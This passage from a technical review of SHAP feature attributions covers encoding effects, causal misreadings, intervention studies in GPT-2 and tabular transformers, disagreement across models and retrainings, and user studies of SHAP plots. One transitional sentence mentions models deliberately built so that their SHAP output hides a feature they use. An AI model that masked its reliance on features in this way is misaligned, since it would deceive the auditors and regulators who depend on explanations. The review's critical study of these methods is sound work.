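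Binning barely changed the ranking of features. The median rank correlation between the original and binned explanations was at least 0.979, and the top three features usually stayed the same. The 20-place shift in Hwang and colleagues' study is an extreme among tens of thousands of people, while Patel reports medians. Patel also kept each categorical feature in one column, so there were fewer places to move. The two studies suggest that reasonable binning usually preserves the main features but can change an individual explanation a lot, particularly when the bins are wide.

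Accuracy is a poor indicator of whether binning has changed the SHAP values. The forest's ROC-AUC never fell by more than 0.0041, yet between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bins, kept the same predicted class but had a change in age's SHAP value well beyond sampling noise. Anyone who compares SHAP values from two reports therefore needs to know how the columns were encoded in each.

The encoding effects above can arise by accident. Researchers have also deliberately built models whose SHAP output hides a feature they use.

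### Causes in the world

It is easy to read SHAP plots causally. If larger discounts have lower SHAP values in a model of subscription renewals, a manager may conclude that discounts drive customers away. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, SHAP co-inventor Scott Lundberg and colleagues, tests this reading in a simulation.

One study used a program that generates 10,000 customers and determines whether each one renews. The study trained XGBoost on eight features and plotted the SHAP values next to the true effects, which were obtained by changing one feature in the program and running it again. The program also uses two variables that are not among the model's features: how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs they encounter.

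| Feature | True effect on renewal | Trend in SHAP values | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Positive | Unrelated to the other causes of renewal |
| Discount | Slightly positive | Negative | Customers who need the product less get larger discounts |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Customers who need the product more report more bugs |
| Advertising spend | None | Positive | It depends on usage and the last upgrade, which do affect renewal |
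| Sales calls | Positive | Positive but too weak | Some of the credit goes to customer interactions, which the calls cause |

The top three features in the bar plot are discount, advertising spend and bugs reported. Two of them have no effect on renewal, and the third has its direction reversed.

A linear version shows how the reversal happens. Let N be a customer's need and D the discount, and suppose the renewal score is 2N + 0.5D. Sales staff set D = E − N, where E is unrelated to need, and N and E both have variance 1. A model that sees only D will learn the slope

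$$0.5+2\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N,D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)}=0.5+2\cdot\frac{-1}{2}=-0.5 .$$

The SHAP value of D is then −0.5 times its distance from the average. This describes the model correctly, and the model predicts as well as a linear model can from the discount alone. But raising one customer's discount doesn't lower their need for the product, so the real effect of the discount is +0.5.

Marginal SHAP doesn't solve this, because the causal argument for it covers only changes to the model's inputs. Entering a larger discount into the model is a different intervention from offering a customer that discount.

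#### Assumptions that allow a causal reading

Dillon and colleagues describe cases in which predictive models can show causal effects. In the simplest case, a feature is independent of the other features and of any unmeasured causes of the outcome, as the economy is in their simulation. If the model has learned the relationship well, the SHAP trend matches the causal effect. Features rarely meet this condition unless someone has assigned their values at random.

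If a feature isn't independent but the analyst has measured all its confounders (variables that affect both the feature and the outcome), double machine learning can estimate its effect. One model predicts the feature from the confounders, and another predicts the outcome from them. The analyst then checks whether the unexplained part of the feature predicts the unexplained part of the outcome. For advertising spend, the method correctly gave no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

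The same method failed for discounts. It still estimated a large negative effect because customers' need for the product was missing from the data, and adjusting for the measured features could not make up for that. Assigning discounts at random would solve the problem by removing the link between discount and need. In the linear example, their covariance would become zero and the slope would be the correct +0.5.

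Adjusting for more columns also does not always improve the estimate. Sales calls affect renewal partly through customer interactions, so controlling for interactions removes part of the effect one wants to measure. Deciding which columns are confounders and which are consequences requires knowing how the data arose, which one cannot learn from SHAP values or the model's accuracy.

*Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) applies these tools to real sales data and reports that double machine learning with several confounders gave the correct sign of an effect. On real data, however, deciding which sign is correct requires information from outside the model.

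### Interventions inside a model

SHAP values depend on a model's outputs, so to learn about its internal process, researchers need a different experiment. They can change an internal part, run the model again and measure the effect, which gives them a known answer about that part.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP values with measured effects in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, trained small classifiers to predict a film review's sentiment from those features, and computed SHAP values for the classifiers. They then strengthened 116 of the features one at a time and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The average SHAP values had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the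 size of the effects, and no detectable correlation with their direction. Integrated Gradients agreed with SHAP far better than either method agreed with the measured effects.

The signed averages probably failed on direction because of how they are calculated. The researchers averaged signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences, with 100 others as background data. For their linear classifier, a feature's average is its weight times the difference between its mean activity in the two samples, so the sign depends partly on chance, as in the earlier section on signed summaries. The weights alone correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effects. Even perfect explanations could have failed the test, because the SHAP values explained the classifiers while the interventions changed GPT-2. The study covers one model, one layer and one task.

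*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt, 2026) tested eight tabular foundation models on 171 classification datasets. These models pass a table through 12 to 24 similar blocks, each with an attention layer. The paper replaced a run of consecutive blocks with a single linear map plus a constant, fitted without using labels for the rows to predict. Replacing half of the blocks lowered the median ROC-AUC by at most 0.002 in every model.

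Some models needed even less depth. With only one block left, TabPFN-3 stayed within a median of 0.007 of its full score, probably because most of the processing happens in the parts that encode the table before the blocks. TabPFNv2 lost 0.101 on average. Regression also needs more depth than classification. TabPFN-3 lost 0.132 in R² with one block, because predicting a number requires ordering all the rows accurately, not just separating classes.

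When Cannistraci and Vogt removed the blocks without adding the linear map, most models did no better than guessing. The rest of the network depends on the changes these blocks make to the internal representation, but a much simpler calculation can make nearly the same changes.

SHAP couldn't have revealed this, and observing the internal activity alone wasn't enough either. In TabICL, the linear map could replace the last block completely, even though that block seemed important because its representation differed most from those of the other blocks.

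The result also depends on the kind of intervention. In an experiment described earlier, making the attention weights between rows equal in layer 9 of TabPFNv2 reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. In Cannistraci and Vogt's tests on eight clinical datasets, replacing any single block of TabPFNv2 except the first with a fitted map lowered ROC-AUC by at most 0.043. Equalising the weights leaves the later layers with input they can't use, whereas a fitted map gives them something close to their usual input. Together, the experiments show that the network depends on the output of layer 9, but that a simpler calculation can supply most of it.

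## What happens when different models are explained on the same data

A bank that trains XGBoost and a tabular transformer on the same loans may find that they predict defaults about equally well, yet income ranks first in one model's SHAP values and fifth in the other's. For a single applicant, income may even have a positive SHAP value in one model and a negative one in the other. Such a conflict has several possible causes:

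| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The models compute different functions | Compare their predictions row by row, not only their accuracy |
| Correlated features let each model rely on a different column | Add up the SHAP values of correlated columns within each row, then compare the sums |
| The SHAP values are on different scales | Explain both models in log-odds, or both in probability |
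| The background data or the way of making features absent differs | Use the same background rows and the same value function |
| Sampling error | Repeat each calculation with new random samples |

Scale, background data and sampling error depend on how the analyst computed the SHAP values, so it makes sense to rule them out as causes of differences before drawing conclusions about the models.

### Different output scales

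*Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (Ombiro and Shibwabo, 2026) compares seven classifiers that detect shading on solar panels, including XGBoost, a random forest and a small neural network, but no transformer. The software returned SHAP values in log-odds for XGBoost and logistic regression and in probability for the other five, so they could not be compared directly. Ombiro and Shibwabo therefore expressed each feature's mean absolute SHAP value as a share of the model's total.

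By this measure, the panels' voltage ranked first for XGBoost, the random forest, a decision tree and a support vector machine. It ranked third for a nearest-neighbour model, fourth for the neural network and fifth for logistic regression. The models ranked here used default settings and were explained on their own training data, whereas the accuracy the paper reports is for tuned models.

Shares remove the units, but they don't put the models on a common scale. Suppose a single model has log-odds of −1 + 10A + 2B, where A is 1 in 10% of rows, B is 1 in half of them, and the two are independent. Marginal SHAP then gives:

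| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP in log-odds | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Share of total in log-odds | 64% | 36% |
| Mean absolute SHAP in probability | 0.090 | 0.208 |
| Share of total in probability | 30% | 70% |

The ranking changes between log-odds and probability because A pushes the log-odds up to 9 or 11, far beyond the point where the probability is almost 1. Most of that push barely changes the probability. Someone who saw only the shares might mistake this effect of scale for a difference between two models in which feature is most important. Computing all the SHAP values on one scale from the start is safer, and KernelSHAP can do this for any model that returns a probability.

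Shares also don't show how much the predictions vary. If two features have mean absolute SHAP values of 2 and 1 in one model and 0.02 and 0.01 in another, their shares are the same, though the second model's output barely varies. Shares also depend on how many columns carry the same information. In the solar data, the grid's voltage stayed near 233 volts, so the difference between grid and panel voltage carried almost the same information as panel voltage. That difference was the nearest-neighbour model's top feature, so the model's ranking is closer to XGBoost's than it looks.

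### Different ways of removing a feature

If a tabular foundation model were the ideal learner described earlier, deleting a column from its context would give the same prediction as averaging its predictions over the column's likely values. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely the two predictions match in real models.

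One table describes wines. The model first predicted a wine's quality without the colour column. It then predicted the quality once with the wine labelled red and once with it labelled white, and these two predictions were averaged, weighted by the model's own probability for each colour. By the rules of probability, this average should equal the first prediction.

None of the six models tested passed on any dataset. For TabPFN-3, the average gap, defined as the largest difference in the probability of any event, ranged from 0.6 to 5 percentage points across ten classification tables. The largest gap for a single wine was 66 points. More accurate models weren't reliably more consistent.

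Klötergens and colleagues didn't compute SHAP values, but the formula allows a rough estimate of the effect. The step in which a feature joins all the others has a weight of 1/M, where M is the number of features. With ten features, a gap of 5 points at that step would change the feature's SHAP value by half a point, and gaps in other coalitions could add to this or cancel it. That change is small for most rows but could reverse the value's sign for a few. A comparison that removes columns for TabPFN and fills them in for XGBoost therefore mixes a difference in method with any difference between the models.

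### Equally accurate models that rely on different columns

Once the calculations match, any remaining disagreement comes from the models. The statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest loss found.

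Correlated features make this set large. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome is their average plus noise with variance 1. Here are three models:

| Model | Variation in the outcome explained | Mean absolute SHAP of x₁ | Mean absolute SHAP of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 46% | 0.80 | 0 |
| x₂ | 46% | 0 | 0.80 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 49% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first two models are equally accurate, but marginal SHAP attributes their predictions to different columns. If the features are normally distributed, conditional SHAP narrows the difference without removing it. It gives x₁ and x₂ mean absolute values of 0.50 and 0.36 in the first model, and 0.36 and 0.50 in the second. The two models give different predictions for real rows, so their explanations should differ somewhat.

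One response is to report the range of each feature's importance across the whole Rashomon set. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes one such measure, model class reliance, which Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed in 2019. According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can now list the complete Rashomon set for decision trees and generalized additive models (sums of one curve per feature), but can only sample it for neural networks.

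Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest and logistic regression on 24 datasets to measure how much their explanations differ. The study kept the roughly 68% of test rows for which all five models predicted the same class, and compared how each pair of models ranked the features for each row.

The average rank correlation was between 0.71 and 0.73 for pairs of boosting programs, about 0.6 between boosting and the random forest, and about 0.4 between tree models and logistic regression. In 77% of the comparisons, at least one of the top three features differed. For census income, the highest-ranked features were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation with XGBoost, and years of education, sex and age with logistic regression.

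A second experiment added neural networks, though again not transformers:

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Comparisons with a correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 49% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 47% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model determines the explanation. This fits the linear models and the trees reasonably well but looks too strong for neural networks, because two neural networks disagreed with each other almost as much as a neural network did with a tree model. Changing from a tree model to a neural network may therefore add little disagreement beyond what retraining a neural network already causes.

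The design also doesn't rule out other causes. The main study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, so the explanation method changed along with the model. Repeated KernelSHAP runs varied only about a twentieth as much as the values from different models, so sampling error isn't the problem, but a different scale or value function could be. With LIME used for all the models on five datasets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Part of that reduction occurs because LIME fits a linear model to everything it explains. Requiring only the same predicted class is also a loose standard, since probabilities of 51% and 99% both count as "yes".

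The paper proves that if the true function contains an interaction, the gap between trees and linear models persists even with unlimited data, because a linear model can't represent the interaction. The theorem doesn't apply to model types that can approximate the same functions, and large tree ensembles and neural networks can both approximate almost any function. More data should therefore bring the predictions of boosted trees and transformers on real rows closer together. Their marginal SHAP values could still differ, because those values also depend on predictions for impossible rows.

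Thackshanaramana proposes using such disagreement by training several models and averaging the rank correlations of their SHAP values for a given row. A fifth model agreed with four others 89% of the time when their average correlation was above 0.7, but only 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the same datasets used to test them, so they may work less well elsewhere.

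### Boosted trees and transformers

In the closest thing to a direct comparison, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) tested TabPFN-3, TabICLv2, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost on simulated data (*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*). They wrote the functions that generated the data, so they could calculate how much each column contributes to the best possible prediction. They then checked how well each fitted model's importance scores matched these true values.

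The study measured Shapley importance with the conditional version of SAGE, which measures contributions to accuracy. On nonlinear functions with ten features, the rank correlation with the true importance was 0.80 for TabPFN-3, 0.81 for TabICLv2, and 0.79 to 0.82 for the boosted ensembles. The transformers were often much better predictors, however, so a large gain in accuracy doesn't guarantee a better importance ranking. On functions made only of interactions, their avoidable error was 22% and 27% of the outcome's variance, compared with 40% to 55% for boosting.

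The transformers had a clearer lead in measuring how well each column alone predicts the outcome. Part of that lead may be because the boosted models fitted to a single column reused settings chosen for the full table.

None of this shows that the transformers and the boosted ensembles ranked the features similarly. Two rankings that each correlate at 0.8 with the true ranking could correlate at as little as 0.28 with each other if they make different mistakes. The study also scored importance over whole datasets, so it provides little evidence on whether the explanations for a single applicant would match between XGBoost and TabPFN, which is still largely an open question for real tables.

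#### Language models that read tables

Some researchers have given table rows as text to general-purpose language models, which are also transformers. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models to predict company bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring professional licences. The prompts contained column names and values but no training examples. The researchers compared the language models' SHAP values with those of a LightGBM model trained on each dataset.

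They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Dataset | Average Kendall's τ with LightGBM | Features with the same SHAP sign |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 0.04 | 55% |
| Loan repayment | 0.15 | 60% |
| Licence expiration | −0.19 | 58% |

Random rankings would have an average τ of 0, and random signs would match half of the time, so the language models' explanations were almost unrelated to LightGBM's. But the language models also predicted poorly, with ROC-AUCs between 0.43 and 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5. They relied on what the column names suggested, while LightGBM learned from thousands of labelled rows, so a match would have been surprising. The result is therefore little evidence about transformers trained for tables.

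In *TABSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) fine-tuned a stronger language model on the Adult census data. Their method deletes features from the prompt and measures how much the predicted class probabilities change. They call XGBoost's TreeSHAP ranking a "proxy ground truth" and report a rank correlation of about 0.65 between it and their own ranking. Their model gave more weight than XGBoost to occupation and education, and less to hours worked.

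XGBoost's SHAP values explain only XGBoost, so they can't be used as ground truth for another model. If the language model relies more on occupation than XGBoost does, a correct explanation of it should rank the features differently. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) makes the general point that explanations should reveal differences between models.

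The paper's own test also suggests that XGBoost's feature ranking was not the right proxy for the language model's. When Chaudhary and colleagues deleted features in the order of their own scores, the language model's confidence fell faster than when they followed XGBoost's order. The test somewhat favours their method, since it deletes features in the same way that they did to compute the scores.

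The correlation of 0.65 is also hard to interpret because the scores compared with TreeSHAP's have no meaningful sign. The method that produces them measures only the size of a change in the probabilities, then shifts the scores so that the lowest is zero and scales them to add up to 1. TreeSHAP uses a different value function and normally a different scale, so several of the causes listed at the start of this section could have lowered the correlation.

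### SHAP and LIME in a credit-risk audit

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) examines a credit model that combines two XGBoost models, LightGBM, CatBoost and a neural network. The data cover 32,581 loan applications in 17 columns. Boosting and neural networks performed almost equally well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.936 for XGBoost and 0.931 for the best neural network.

The SHAP rankings of the five models were similar. On average, a pair of models shared 8.6 of their top ten features, and the Kendall's τ between their rankings was 0.78. Loan grade and loan size relative to income were in the top three for all five.

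These averages probably overstate the agreement between trees and neural networks. Two random top-ten lists from 17 columns would already share about six features. Also, six of the ten pairs compare one boosted ensemble with another. If those six pairs had a τ of 0.9, a τ of only about 0.6 for the four pairs that include the neural network would give the same average.

Pratama and Tseng also compared SHAP with LIME on the combined model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. They ranked 20 of the 28 pairs formed by the eight shared features in the same order (τ = 0.43, p = 0.18). LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

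A likely reason is that the methods measure different things. LIME's coefficients describe how the output changes near a row, whereas mean absolute SHAP also depends on how common each value is. Pratama and Tseng averaged the two sets of scores to get a more robust ranking, but concluded that such an average is "not the consensus of anything".

#### A sign that looks unstable

The more common sign of income's SHAP value appeared in only 53% of the explained rows, which the audit describes as close to a coin flip. The researchers treat this as a weakness of the explanations and attribute some of it to interactions between features.

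A simpler explanation is that the sign of income's SHAP value depends on whether an applicant's income is above or below average, as in the earlier example of years of education. If about half of the applicants are on each side, the signs split about evenly, even in a linear model where higher income always lowers risk. The split is therefore not evidence of instability. A better test would be whether income's SHAP value for the same applicant keeps its sign after retraining or in another model of similar accuracy.

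#### A column that stands in for others

Correlated columns had a clearer effect. In a logistic regression on the same data, the interest rate and a record of earlier default had some of the largest coefficients, but in the combined model they ranked twelfth and sixteenth by mean absolute SHAP. The lender's loan grade already reflects both, and the combined model could use the grade directly.

A rejection letter based on these SHAP values would leave out the applicant's earlier defaults, even though they had influenced the grade. It would describe the model correctly but mislead the applicant about the decision.

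### Retraining the same model

Retraining the same type of model on the same data can also change the explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The instability mainly involves correlated features. In the paper's credit model example, income ranks above the debt-to-income ratio in about half the training runs and below it in the rest.

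They prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: it matches the order of importance in each trained model.
- Stable: it stays the same after retraining.
- Complete: it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces one that relies more on the debt ratio. A faithful and complete ranking ranks income above the debt ratio for the first model and below it for the second, so it isn't stable. This proof assumes that training can produce both models, which is plausible when the two features are almost interchangeable.

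Boosting can exaggerate small differences between two correlated features. The feature that the first tree splits on absorbs much of their shared signal, leaving less for the other to explain in later trees. In an idealised model of boosting, Caraker and colleagues find that the first feature's importance exceeds the other's by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation, or about 2.8 when ρ = 0.8. The exact factor assumes that importance is proportional to split counts, which is often untrue for SHAP values. Random forests build their trees independently, so the imbalance tends to average out.

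Their remedy, DASH, trains many models and averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP. Features whose average difference is small compared with its random variation count as tied. For two features that do differ, the number of models needed is about

$$M_{\min}=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the average difference in importance and σ is its standard deviation across training runs. If σ is three times Δ, this gives 25 models and leaves about a 5% chance of the wrong order. If the features are truly equal, Δ is zero and no number of models will settle the order.

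The averaged ranking describes a collection of models, but the bank uses only one of them for loan decisions. The bank could instead decide with the average of all the models' outputs. Because SHAP values are linear, the averaged model's SHAP values are the averages of the individual models' signed values, provided the scale and background data are the same. The explanation would then describe the model in use and would usually change less after the next retraining.

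Retraining can test whether a ranking is stable only if the training involves randomness. Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost twice with different random seeds, found a rank correlation of 1.000, and concluded that randomness in training plays no role. But by default XGBoost uses every row and every column for each tree, so a new seed normally gives an identical model. Caraker and colleagues attribute the changes in ranking partly to random subsampling. An analyst who trains 25 models to check stability has to turn on subsampling or redraw the training rows, because otherwise all 25 may be identical.

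### What agreement between models supports

If SHAP values rank income first for both a boosted ensemble and a transformer, with the same trend and on a common scale, the pattern is probably not a quirk of one fitted model. Agreement is stronger evidence when the models are less alike. XGBoost and LightGBM build similar trees from the same rows, so their agreement adds less than agreement between XGBoost and TabPFN.

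Similar SHAP rankings don't show that the models work the same way internally, because different calculations can produce even identical functions. Comparing signed values or dependence plots is a stricter test of similarity, but it still only compares how the models' outputs depend on their inputs.

Agreement between models does not show that a pattern is causal, because all the models learn from the same data. In the solar study, panel voltage was the top feature for four of the seven classifiers, and shading could plausibly lower voltage for physical reasons. But heat also lowers voltage, and all the shading examples that the researchers took from an existing public dataset fall between 10:00 and 17:00, while many of the normal readings come from early morning or late afternoon.

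Ombiro and Shibwabo therefore trained a random forest on the time of day alone, and it scored 0.44 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With all 29 features but no artificial extra examples of faults, the nearest-neighbour model and the neural network scored 0.44 and 0.45. So the models could have agreed on voltage partly because it reflects when each reading was taken. Explaining an eighth model on the existing data would not settle this. The researchers recommend repeating the comparison with normal readings from the same hours and similar sunlight.

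## How people read SHAP plots

A loan officer may read a SHAP plot correctly without making better decisions, or trust it without knowing what its bars measure. Researchers therefore measure understanding, trust and decisions separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, lists trust as a common questionnaire measure, while measures of reliance record what people do. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

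### Bar, waterfall and force plots

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, trained a LightGBM model to predict Boston house prices from 12 features and explained its predictions for two houses. They drew the SHAP values as a signed bar chart, a waterfall plot or a force plot, which lays the contributions end to end along a line, with positive ones on one side of the prediction and negative ones on the other.

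The first study had 267 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw two of the three plot types, one for each house, and answered nine questions about each plot:

- Two about size, such as which feature contributed most.
- Four about sign, such as whether a feature had a positive or negative impact.
- Three about additivity, such as the combined effect of two features.

Converting the study's regression coefficients to probabilities gives these rates of correct answers for a typical participant:

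| Question type | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Sign | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Questions about sign and additivity were much harder than questions about size. Overall, people did about as well with waterfall plots as with bar charts, even though the waterfall layout is meant to show how contributions add up. Waterfall plots had a small advantage on sign and additivity only when people saw them second. People did worse with force plots mainly when they saw them first, and the gap disappeared among those who had already worked with one of the other plots.

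Two unusual questions lowered the scores. One sign question asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", but 91% of participants expected a rise or a fall. Even if everyone had answered the other three sign questions correctly, the average across all four could not have exceeded about 77%. An additivity question asked for the smallest set of features that would lift the price above a given amount. Many people chose a set that was large enough but not the smallest, and accepting those answers would have raised the share of correct answers to 52%. Leaving out both questions did not change the main findings.

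The answer key for the additivity question is also debatable. The question is which features would raise the price if the model considered them, and to get the keyed answer, people must add those features' SHAP values to the base value. When features interact, that sum can differ from the model's expected output. In the four-row example, the base value plus A's SHAP value for the row (1,1) is 2.75, but the expected output when only A is known is 2.5.

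In a second study with 279 new participants, Collaris and colleagues flipped the waterfall plot to read from top to bottom and moved the force plot's positive contributions to the right. Neither change improved results notably. Across both studies, people who reported more knowledge of AI found the plots more informative but gave slightly fewer correct answers. The researchers tentatively recommend bar charts and advise against force plots. They tested explanations of single predictions, so their results don't show how well people read beeswarm plots or other summaries of a whole dataset.

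### How data scientists used the plots

An earlier study did include dataset summaries. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists as they examined a model of the Adult census data. Five used SHAP with a LightGBM model. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, and viewed that model's own plots.

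The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average age, which made predictions jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong with age, and on average people found 2.5 of the six problems. They still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Some used the plots to explain away suspicious patterns instead of investigating them.

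Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, who again used either SHAP or a GAM. About half saw the correct plots. For the rest, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

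Only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis measured for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for plots of the whole dataset. About half misunderstood it completely, often thinking that it showed the model's predictions or the true labels. These figures combine SHAP and GAM users. The standard was strict, since repeating the axis title didn't count as accurate.

GAM users answered more questions about the plots correctly than SHAP users and reported less mental effort. The two groups also examined different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the plots, although the models were about equally accurate. People with more machine-learning experience read the plots better and were more cautious about deployment. This differs from the result for AI knowledge in the house-price study, possibly because that study recruited from the general public and used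 a broad self-rating.

### Common misreadings

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The interviewees used a SHAP chart to answer questions and explained their reasoning as they went. All nine correctly identified the largest contributions and their signs, but several also drew conclusions that the chart could not support. The table lists these unsupported conclusions with misreadings from other studies.

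| Misreading | Where it appeared | What the plot actually supports |
|---|---|---|
| The sign shows what would happen if the feature increased | Four of the nine people whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed, and probably many of the 91% in the house-price study | The feature's current value moved this prediction above or below the base value |
| The signs show an applicant which features to raise or lower | Three of the nine interviewees | Advice requires running the model again with the new values |
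| The SHAP axis shows predictions or labels | Many participants in the survey by Kaur and colleagues | The axis shows contributions to the distance from the base value |
| One person's ranking should match the ranking for the whole model | One interviewee, who could not see why the two differed | A feature can matter more for one row than it does on average |
| A larger SHAP value means the feature matters more in the real world | Published papers, according to Sarpong and Commey | The value describes the model, not the causes of the outcome |

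Collaris and colleagues suggest that some of their participants may have used common sense instead of the plot. Someone who knows that crime makes an area less attractive may expect a higher crime rate to lower the predicted price, whatever the bars show. The interviews provide clearer evidence that the plot itself can mislead. One interviewee reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and the applicant should increase them. As the earlier education example showed, that conclusion may be right, but the SHAP values alone don't establish it.

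Experts make the same mistake. Sarpong and Commey report that applied papers have described a feature's SHAP value as the amount the prediction would change if the feature increased by one unit.

Kaur and colleagues asked people to rank features in a plot of mean absolute SHAP values and describe its axes, but none of these studies directly tested whether people mistake a long bar in such a plot for a positive effect.

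### Warnings, text and other remedies

Showing more kinds of explanation doesn't necessarily correct a misreading. Xuan and colleagues gave interviewees a dashboard with the SHAP chart and two other displays. One showed how the applicant's score would change as a single feature varied, and the other showed a small set of changes that would improve it. Together, the three displays contained the answers to all the questions. But many interviewees kept using the display they found most intuitive, and some treated agreement between displays as proof that they had read the first one correctly. A chatbot that gave the right explanation without pointing out the mistake didn't reliably help either.

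The researchers therefore built a chatbot that warns users when a plot can't answer their question and explains why. The full version then shows an explanation that can answer it. They tested it online with 316 people, 158 of whom saw SHAP charts while the rest saw curves for single features.

People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of these questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The results for SHAP were:

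| | SHAP chart with a short note | Chatbot with warnings | Chatbot with warnings and further explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Correct on all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Correct on the four the chart could answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Correct on the six it could not answer (calculated from the rows above) | about 37% | about 50% | about 73% |

The chatbot groups also did better on questions the chart could answer, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. But they spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group without a chatbot, so extra practice may explain part of the gain. The online study also had no group that received further explanations without warnings, so the evidence that such explanations are not enough comes only from the nine interviews. The experiment did not test whether people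 remembered the warnings later or made better decisions.

Replacing a chart with text can make an explanation more appealing. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, among members of the public and medical students. Participants reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1. Once the researchers accounted for format, only the text version of Occlusion-1 did better than the SHAP chart. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the text, and it applies to how well people felt they understood the explanation rather than how correctly they interpreted it.

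Text can also change how often people follow a model without making them more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by explanations written by a language model. Across 6,400 decisions, the type of explanation had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44) but did affect how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03). The effect on reliance was small, accounting for about 3% of the variance by the study's measure. The explanations were narratives, so the result applies only indirectly to SHAP plots.

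### Trust and satisfaction

People often like SHAP plots, but opinions vary with the audience and the purpose. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals found SHAP useful for a quick overview of a risk score. Eight of them wanted it combined with other explanations, such as examples of changes that would lower a patient's risk. The dashboard interviews suggest that combined explanations would also need to state what readers can and cannot learn from each display.

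In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts judging explanations under the EU's data-protection law were less positive. Some found the SHAP plots confusing, and two thought they could mislead people. Others thought a plot could at least help a customer decide what to ask about when contesting a decision.

Frequent use of explanations doesn't show that people understand them. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations of their schedules. Nurses who used them more were also more satisfied (r = 0.46), but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at them. The study didn't test whether the nurses interpreted the rankings correctly.

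### Fraud review

Whether SHAP appears to improve decisions can depend on what it is compared with. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) had fraud analysts review real transactions in three stages. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also a model's fraud score, and finally also an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, which explains tree models.

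All three explanation methods made the analysts more accurate than they were with only the data and score. But the analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the data, which a study without a data-only condition would not have shown. Because the researchers added information in stages, practice or fatigue may also have affected the results.

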